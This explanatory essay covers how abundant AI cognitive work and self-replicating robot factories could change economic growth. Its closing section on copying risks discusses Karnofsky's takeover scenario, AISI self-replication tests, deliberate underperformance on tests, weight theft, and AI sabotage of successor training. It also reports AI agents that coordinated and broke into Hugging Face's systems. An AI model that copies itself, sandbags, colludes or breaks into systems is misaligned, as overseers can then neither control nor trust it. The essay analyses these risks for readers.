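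The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose cognitive work earns a share $s$ of today's income. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and cognitive work becomes unlimited, its term in the formula falls to zero, and Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

| Share of income from tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
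|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of US GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no ceiling |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no ceiling |
| One-half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | no ceiling |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | no ceiling |

If cognitive work earns a third of income, an unlimited supply of it might raise output by less than a fifth or more than triple it, depending on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs. Whether the share is a third or a half matters less, at least in the middle of this range.

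These figures hold only if nobody changes jobs, but some people whose office work AI had taken over would move to physical work. Barnett assumes that half would. If 34% of work is remote, the physical workforce would then grow by about a quarter, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling would rise from about 1.5 to 1.9 times today's output.

Moving workers out of cognitive occupations could be slow and unpleasant. Korinek and colleagues note that only about one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job switch between cognitive and other occupations. In their most extreme scenario, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no progress in robotics, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI and growing by 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would have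 been, because workers there have become the scarce input. They attach no probability to this scenario, and in their mildest one GDP is only 1.6% higher.

### Food or cloth?

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI's cognitive work and human physical work, because AI's cognitive work hasn't been abundant yet. Economists have to infer the elasticity from other cases, and their estimates differ enormously.

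Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Many studies have estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, and they almost always get values below 1. One review argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent papers get 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard these values as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates include cases in which machines take over a task from people.

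They also look at computers. In the late 1990s, the share of US private business income that went to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. As with food, the share has since fallen, to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown immensely. This is good evidence about the tasks computers did in those years, but an AI that can take over new tasks might increase the share again.

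Barnett thinks the elasticity is far above 1. During the pandemic, about a third of US workers switched to working from home, and GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He thinks GDP would have fallen much more if in-person work were hard to replace, and that much of the actual fall came from people leaving work altogether. He fitted his formula to the data and got an elasticity of 12.9, but says this figure should be treated with great caution. He also considers the elasticity between workers with more and less education, as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and physical work. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value closer to 4 after allowing for journals' preference for lower results.

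The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work. If remote work has a weight of 34% and increases a hundredfold while physical work stays fixed, output rises to 1.5 times today's level at an elasticity of 0.5, 4.8 times at 1, and about 26 times at 4.

The pandemic is weak evidence for high values of the elasticity. Most people who went home had jobs that suited it, and they kept doing those jobs while others kept the warehouses, farms and hospitals running. Barnett accepts that much of the work that moved home could perhaps always have been done remotely, and was done in offices out of habit or for a small gain in productivity. He replies that AI could then take over more of the economy, so the effect would still be large. That is true, but the table shows that a larger share doesn't remove the ceiling if the elasticity is low.

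The estimates for education have a different problem. Employers can substitute between people fairly easily, since a graduate can stack shelves and a shop can sometimes use one well-trained worker instead of two untrained ones, but that doesn't mean they can substitute between tasks. An elasticity above 1 also implies that an economy could produce something with no physical work, which can't be right because people need to eat. The true elasticity probably falls as firms substitute, because they would make the easy substitutions first, such as video calls for business trips, and then find it harder and harder to replace the rest.

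Barnett's pessimistic value is 0.5, which some studies use for food and all other goods. He considers it unrealistically low. Korinek and colleagues use the same number as their standard assumption, though they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The low values look more plausible for a very large increase in cognitive work over a few years. They are a weaker guide to what happens over decades, when people have time to find other ways of doing things. (The support for low values is also less independent than it looks, since Charles Jones helped write both of the 2026 papers that use them.)

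### When the list of automated tasks keeps growing

History suggests that automation raises productivity much less when it can't spread to some kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for work that people used to do. AI without robots could spread through office work in the same way, but not to physical work such as construction.

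In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the economy changes surprisingly slowly even when automation spreads to physical tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

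These dates depend on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated in each decade. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. The paper is an early draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change. The general argument about weak links doesn't depend on these numbers.

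### Getting more out of the same pairs of hands

The least realistic assumption in the two-task example is that physical work stays fixed. Once cognitive work is unlimited, total output rises in proportion to physical output. If better planning lets the same workers and machines produce 50% more, the ceiling on total output in the example rises from 2 to 3.

Much of the economy may be able to change without robots. Suppose builders on a site spend 40% of their time waiting for materials or other trades, or redoing faulty work. An AI that halves this lost time increases their useful hours by a third. It could also design houses that take fewer hours to build, and coach inexperienced workers through unfamiliar jobs. Once there is no lost time left to save, the AI has to change the work itself, and the new method may need tools that somebody has to make first.

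Cognitive work can also produce substitutes for physical work. During the pandemic, doctors saw many patients by video instead of at a clinic. A new drug that people take at home might replace an operation and a week of nursing care. Inventions like these make the elasticity higher in the long run than it is in any one year, but they won't replace all physical work. Someone who needs a new roof, for example, still needs it built.

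GDP may also be a poor measure of how much has changed. Korinek and colleagues leave AI's use in the home out of their model because it falls largely outside GDP. If a free AI tutor teaches a child algebra, the family is better off but GDP hardly changes, and it might even fall if the parents used to pay a human tutor. The mismatch is larger for food, since farming's 1% or 2% share of GDP is a poor guide to what would happen without it.

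Political and military power can also change much faster than output. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow down AI's benefits but speed up its risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering might hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could run either. A ceiling on GDP also doesn't limit how intelligent AI systems become.

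### Ordinary work or research?

Research might be the most important use of digital workers if better methods and inventions can raise the ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this view. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the paper estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's pace, and technology would advance much faster.

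In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Output per hour has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that formal research accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of this. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Companies also capture only part of the benefit of their own research, so they have more reason to use AI for work that customers pay for directly.

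Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before it automates most other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for one of the five most important. The other four include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely.

Erdil and Barnett's figure for research comes from a period when research effort grew slowly, so it may be a poor guide to a period when effort grows a thousandfold. Suppose AI made research ten times as productive and its contribution to growth rose in proportion, from 0.4 percentage points a year to 4. Output per hour would then grow by about 5.5% a year instead of 1.9%. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for research could add at least a few percentage points to growth, but they think using it for everything else would add more.

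That comparison depends on robots, because "everything else" includes physical labour. Without robots, AI can take over only the cognitive part of ordinary work. If that part earns a third of income and the elasticity is 0.5, even an unlimited amount of it would raise output by at most 50%. An extra 3.6 points of growth a year from research would take about 12 years to add as much, but could continue afterwards. AI would therefore probably add more to output through ordinary office work at first, and through research later.

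Twelve years may be optimistic, because a tenfold speed-up in research needs laboratories as well as ideas. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. They call this a likely lower bound, because in their model research receives a nearly fixed share of GDP and new ideas don't lead to more automation. Research on robots would probably have the largest effect on the ceiling, and robotics engineers still have to build and test physical prototypes.

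## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Physical work would stop being scarce if robots could do it and also build more robots. On the robotics site Robohub, John Payne (2014) called this a much stronger candidate for a singularity than AI. Robots would build factories, which would build more robots, until they reached unavoidable limits on resources.

For this to work, robots have to do nearly everything that factory workers, builders and miners do. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected such robots to develop roughly as animals did, learning to see and move before learning to reason.

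### Thirty years of Moravec's paradox

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) recalls that when researchers first connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robot-control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Programs that only had to reason already did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. By 1993 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable. People now use the name Moravec's paradox for this pattern, in which many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa.

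Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that people aren't very good at it, but had no competition until recently.

He estimated that reasoning programs had solved only about a millionth of the problem, and he expected robotics to make "the fastest progress on the hardest problems". He predicted that general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile would arrive by 2010. Robots would learn on the job, as mammals do, in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s, and reason like people only in the 2030s.

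The paradox has held up much better than the forecast. Reasoning was last on Moravec's list, but AI systems were producing original mathematical proofs by 2026. Robohub reported in October of that year that no robot could reliably do a whole load of laundry. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the delay in robotics. Moravec thought matching a human brain would take ten trillion operations a second, which is almost exactly what one copy of Mistral Large 4 needs to write 100 tokens a second. He was right that robots would practise in simulation in the 2020s, though they mostly do it in data centres.

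Part of the reason may be a shortage of data. The internet has plenty of text but very few recordings of how hard to grip a wet plate. If this is the main obstacle, it could shrink quickly as companies collect more data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test by the robot maker Figure in 30 unfamiliar homes. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. With a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, the rate was only 9%. Figure ran the test itself, but the difference is large.

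### Human workers with AI managers

Physical output could rise a lot before robots get much better. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough, divides this growth into three stages: human labour directed by AI, autonomous robot factories, and finally much smaller machines.

In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they do and advise them as they work. The AI would also plan the work of whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

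- *More productive workers: 2.* In studies of mostly manual jobs, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- *Better-run firms: 3.* Top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- *More manual workers: 2.* People whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds down to about 10. The paper's forum summary suggests that this could happen within a few years.

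This estimate is probably too high. The first two factors overlap if top firms do well partly because they employ the best workers. Top firms may also have better equipment, and better advice won't help an operator fire more bricks in a kiln that is already full. Doubling the manual workforce would be difficult too. Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home, and if everyone in those jobs switched to physical work, the number of workers in the remaining jobs would grow by only about 60%.

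If the true factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would still rise 4.5-fold from a change that mostly needs software and phones. But workers might reasonably object to having a camera on them all day, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people could lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra productivity.

### Where the one-year figure comes from

People can work only so efficiently, so further growth would eventually need robots. A self-replicating factory can be a large group of factories that together make every machine they use, without any single robot building a copy of itself. The robot doubling time is how long such a group takes to produce another of equal size.

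Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{value of physical capital}}{\text{value added each year}}.$$

Value added is the value of a firm's output minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they had. If they had spent all their value added on more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled what they had in about 2.1 years.

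Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. The doubling time would be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because robots would have to replace the human labour that produces part of the value. But automated factories could run day and night, and they think excellent AI management could also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

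The data therefore suggest a doubling time of about two years, which a judgement about AI management shortens to one. Even two years would be extremely fast for a whole industrial economy, but Davidson and Hadshar note that some individual products, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, have doubled in number about every two years when demand was high.

They also calculate how quickly a robot could earn back its cost, but give this method less weight. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

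The stock of robots couldn't double that quickly, because the price of one robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, of which $10,000 pays for a factory whose owner spreads the cost over ten years. If the factory has to pay for itself in one year, that part rises to $100,000 and the robot costs $190,000. The robot then takes nine or ten months to earn back its cost. Building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two would raise the cost further. After allowing for these costs, and for savings from AI doing the design and planning, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year.

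Prices are an unreliable guide to this kind of growth because a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce. A few hundred million robots would make labour much cheaper.

### An estimate from 402 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, gets a similar result from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Related tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to track physical quantities such as tons of steel quite closely.

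The method works as follows in an imaginary economy where everything is made of steel and robots do all the work. Its plant weighs 60 tonnes and produces 100 tonnes of steel a year. Of this, 40 tonnes go back into production as materials and 10 replace worn-out equipment, leaving 50 tonnes for new plant. After a year the plant weighs 110 tonnes, 83% more than before, and at that rate it doubles in about 14 months.

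With many industries, the calculation has to find a mix of products that lets all of them grow at the same rate, $g$:

$$x = Ax + gBx.$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's annual output, $A$ gives the materials and replacements needed per unit of output, and $B$ gives the plant needed per unit. In the steel economy, $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 0.6, so $g$ is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or 83%.

| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
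|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, all spare output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Making robots and their chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate, because they would be such a small part of total output.

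The similarity between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the main method they use. But Binder's calculation also covers power stations, mines and construction, while Davidson and Hadshar use figures for manufacturing alone.

Both estimates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder separately modelled how today's economy might become automated. He found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. At first, goods would get more expensive, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders.

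The most important assumption in both estimates is that robots can do every necessary task. If AI management added nothing, the doubling time might be two years instead of one, but if some tasks still need people, the number of people eventually limits growth. Binder replies that workers could move to whatever robots can't do. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it runs out of workers. If they have to do one task in five, it can grow only fivefold, or a little more than two doublings. Either way, a great many people would have to learn new jobs.

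Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. The robot wouldn't need very good hands. People have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the 1940s. This is a good argument about an AI that can do every remote job, but it is a much weaker guide to when robots will improve if AI masters programming and mathematics years before work that needs quick reactions.

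### Stronger feedback, but a slower start

Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that factories can multiply without new ideas, while software progress depends on a steady supply of them.

The industrial explosion would still probably start later. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work first, because it involves fewer kinds of task, provides more training data and avoids the complications of the physical world. They also expect robots to improve more slowly. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, whereas AI algorithms do so every year or less. A company that had just perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them,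 but it could run millions of copies of a new AI model immediately.

Physical growth could speed up later if each generation of robots is cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would take one to five doublings for robots. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. After 12 doublings, which would take less than six years, there would be about 4,000 times as many robots.

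If this pattern never stopped, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the limit. If robots were as energy-efficient as human bodies, which use about 100 watts each, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power $10^{14}$ robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive.

The fastest growth would probably come from much smaller machines, because small things generally take less time to build. Some bacteria can double their numbers in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat the flies and rats as evidence that machines with some kind of brain could eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison makes fast doubling look easier than it would be for machines, since rats don't have to build power stations or chip factories. It still suggests that no basic physical law rules out such speeds,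 but nobody knows how to build machines that small and versatile.

Their calculation for robots also extrapolates learning curves over nine orders of magnitude. The doubling time falls to a few hours with median assumptions and to less than a second with the most optimistic ones, which is a good reason not to take the method too literally. They also warn that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and delay everything else.

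### How many robots there are

The number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, it would double about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be healthy but far from explosive growth.

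Manufacturers have room for many more robots. The federation's *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has one for every nine.

Humanoid robots are increasing much faster, from a very small base. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 in the same period of 2025. Shipments doubled roughly every six months. But people built these robots using spare capacity and parts from an already enormous economy. A small industry can grow this way for years without its robots helping to make more robots.

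The number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the global total at just over 22,000, while Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid.

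Most of these robots do very little industrial work. The consultancy IDC (2026) found that over 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In early 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13% of shipments, which would be about 2,900 robots, and logistics for 5%, according to Counterpoint. Theme parks, shops and other public places still accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). An official of the robotics federation said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that carmakers were running trials with at most a few dozen humanoids in their plants.

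Forecasts of shipments in 2030 range from about 500,000 to Bank of America's 1.2 million. If shipments reached a million in 2030 and then doubled every year, they would pass 100 million a year in 2037.

### How well the robots work

On a few repetitive jobs, robots are now close to human reliability. Xiaomi uses a humanoid robot to load nuts at one station in its car factory. Between March and July 2026, the robot's success rate there rose from 90.2% to 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta* (2026). At the line's pace of 76 seconds a cycle, the robot would fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift and a person about four times. The robot's success rate at two newer tasks was 90%.

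Suppose a factory had 1,000 stations like this one, each with a 98% success rate, and a person took three minutes to fix each failure. About 47 people could look after the factory, or roughly one for every 21 stations. This is close to Binder's example in which people do one task in 20. At a 90% success rate, the factory would need about 240 people.

Most factory work is less predictable than loading nuts, though. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment robots from the company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate for one type of product and fabric. Aitu's general manager says such robots can do individual steps well but can't run a whole production process without people. Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) also say humanoids struggle when a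 task departs from its programmed routine.

Humanoid robots are also slow. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech admits its Walker S2 is only 30% to 50% as productive as a person. Someone also has to change the robot's hands for different tasks. UBTech aims to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027. More specialised robots can be faster. On a Chinese car-parts line, one cut the time to tap holes in seat-belt components from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

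These figures come from the companies that make the robots, which have an incentive to publish their best results, but some are still modest. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks. Aitu expects its robot to take about 18 months. The comparison isn't exact, because Chinese garment workers earn less than $30 an hour, but it shows that real payback times can be much longer than ideal ones.

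### Parts and minerals

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to make its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder expects prices in the tens of thousands of dollars if companies make humanoids in the same numbers as cars, since both consist mostly of metal, motors, batteries and electronics.

Finding the right parts may be harder than these prices suggest. Elon Musk has said that nearly all of Optimus's components are new and have no supply chain, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026). If each robot needs 30 motors, a company making a million robots a year needs 30 million suitable motors, and a shortage of a single type of bearing for them could stop the whole line. Binder's tables don't show such shortages because they group thousands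 of products into each industry, but he notes that the machine tools needed to make more robots are in short supply.

New factories can fix a shortage of motors or bearings in a few years. Minerals could in principle limit growth for longer, but mining makes up only about 1% of output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its cost would slow growth very little. He expects only oil to truly run short. Davidson and Hadshar point out that economies have repeatedly got around shortages by using less of a material, finding a substitute or mining it more efficiently. But past economies never had to double their mining every year, and Davidson and Hadshar still consider resources an important question for further research.

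### One skill in many bodies

Moravec expected robots to receive many of their programs over high-speed networks, and he was right that a robot's skills and its body would be separate products. A robot's controller is software, so its maker can copy a new skill to every compatible robot. UBTech's chief brand officer describes a feedback loop in which more robots in real workplaces collect more data, which improves all the robots.

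AgiBot, another Chinese manufacturer, had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Suppose a company has 20,000 robots and each does 40% as much work as a person. Together they do the work of 8,000 people. A software update that raises the figure to 80% doubles this to 16,000 overnight. The company could look for another update to double its output again, but at some point the motors can't move any faster and the hands can't hold anything smaller. After that, it has to build 20,000 more robots to double its output.

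Better software might also allow new uses for the 5 million industrial robots already in factories. Binder points out that such arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. An AI controller with cameras could let the same arm handle parts that arrive in different positions, or switch to a new product in an afternoon. This gain would come quickly, as it would when AI takes over existing chips. But most of these arms can't move between buildings or climb ladders, so AI would still need many new machines to build the next factory.

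## How does easy copying change the risk of catastrophe?

AI systems could do great harm long before robots are common, because people already run banks, power grids and many weapons through computers. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that systems no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity if they tried, simply because there would be so many of them. He expects the hardware used to train such a system to be able to run several hundred million copies of it. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware, perhaps bringing their number into the billions. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

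Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies work together against people, and leaves why they might do so to other essays. Without that assumption, 300 million copies would simply be a very large workforce. His argument is therefore about how bad things could get if AI systems turned against people, not how likely that is.

One reply is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the copies, but he thinks a large population could find a way around it, for example with help from people it had paid, deceived or threatened. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and people still start fighting very quickly when they see a chance of winning. He also doesn't think it would help much for rival companies and governments to have their own AI if the systems on every side cooperated.

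A better reason for doubt is that the first human-level copies might be expensive to run, an objection that *Scaling inference* applies to Karnofsky's numbers. Ord notes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if each copy needed 100 times as much inference, the developer could run only 1% as many. Several hundred million copies would become several million, which is still more than the whole US military but no longer comparable to the human population. Ord adds that expensive early systems would give researchers time to study them and demonstrate them to world leaders before the systems had much effect on society.

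*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique by a self-described non-specialist, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, or find useful work for them all, but says Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on such large numbers. That seems right, since a few million copies with a shared plan could be more dangerous than a billion without one.

Governments that watch data centres could easily notice a large population of copies from its power use, but might well miss a small group. If each copy used 136 watts, as in the example with Mistral Large 4, 300 million copies would need about 41 gigawatts, more than 20 times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. A hundred copies would need only 13.6 kilowatts, about as much as five or six electric ovens. Ord also points out that inference is much easier to spread over many sites than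 training is.

### Could a model copy itself?

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people make most of the copies because copying is profitable. A model that could copy itself onto other computers without being asked would be much harder to switch off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for some of the abilities this would require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% across 11 of its 20 self-replication evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

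The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes these as "controlled tests, not real-world use". The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models also did worse on the later steps than the early ones, which makes success even less likely. The AI Security Institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

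That conclusion is about models from 2025, and the trend was steeply upward. Tests like these could also miss an ability if a model deliberately did badly. AISI found that models can do this when told to, but hadn't detected any doing it unprompted.

### Nobody can recall a stolen file

A company can stop a copy of a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back stolen weights. The company still has its own copy of the weights after the theft, so it may not notice. The thief can make more copies straight away, so finding and deleting one doesn't undo the theft.

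The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights and defines five levels of security. Level 1 is enough to stop amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop professional criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop a determined attack by one of the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in an interview with Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies had told him China had probably already got in and could take what it wanted. An outsider's guess and a second-hand remark are weak evidence, but both suggest that a capable state could steal the weights if it tried hard enough.

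The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would take 97 days to leave a data centre, rather than 14 minutes. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect because, as RAND points out in a later report, they exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In July 2026 senior US officials accused Chinese companies, including the developer of Kimi K3, of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

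Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Anyone can then study or adapt the model, but AISI warns that users can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the developer later finds a dangerous weakness, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

Ord thinks that easy copying makes theft of a model's weights sound worse than it is, because the thief still has to pay for inference. Stealing the weights saves only the cost of training an equally good model, which he says has been falling by a factor of about four a year. If the model needs a lot of inference, a thief who runs it on a large scale will spend far more on inference than the theft saved. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same argument more cautiously, saying the value of protecting weights may fall "somewhat".

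The argument applies well to a thief who wants millions of digital workers, but much less well to a terrorist group that wants help with one attack. Eight chips are enough to run Mistral Large 4, and a small group may not need more.

Securing a model's weights can only delay the spread of its capabilities, since other developers will eventually be able to train an equally good model. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". If a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, for example, keeping its weights secure for a year gives hospitals that long to fix the flaws.

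### When every copy has the same flaw

Suppose 1,000 people each run a power station, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of obeying a forged order to shut it down. If everyone gets the order, one station will shut down on average, and most places will keep their power. Now suppose identical copies of an AI run the stations and all react to the order in the same way. The average is still one shutdown, but there is now a 99.9% chance that no stations shut down and a 0.1% chance that they all do.

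The same applies to goals. If training gives a model a goal that its developers didn't intend, every copy has it. Human conspirators have to find each other and risk approaching someone loyal, whereas each copy can make a good guess at what the others want. Kokotajlo says that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their best few models, there are "basically 10 minds" making almost all the decisions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately coordinated with each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

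A flaw could also pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that if systems with unwanted goals do the research, they could sabotage the training of their successors. People would be less likely to notice as they did less of the work themselves and lost the expertise to check it.

Uniformity also has a big advantage, because developers can learn about all the copies by testing one. A company that finds a flaw can correct all its copies the same day, whereas an employer has to retrain staff one at a time. This makes flaws that appear often much less worrying. It helps less with a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, such as when the copies have a real opportunity to take control, because developers can't safely create those circumstances in a test.

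Companies could use different models to check each other. That would help if the models had different flaws, but they may share some if their developers used similar data and methods. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI.

### Who would control the workforce?

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Whoever had an AI's weights and enough chips would control a workforce of copies that couldn't resign, might all obey, and perhaps wouldn't report a crime. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important government jobs could reduce the number of people whose support someone needs to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself.

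The balance of power between countries could also change. Chan and colleagues think a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Its rivals might foresee this and attack first.

But copying also makes a monopoly hard to keep. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models with published weights are only about four months behind the best private ones. That is a short lead at today's pace. If progress became ten times as fast and competitors stayed four months behind, the lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

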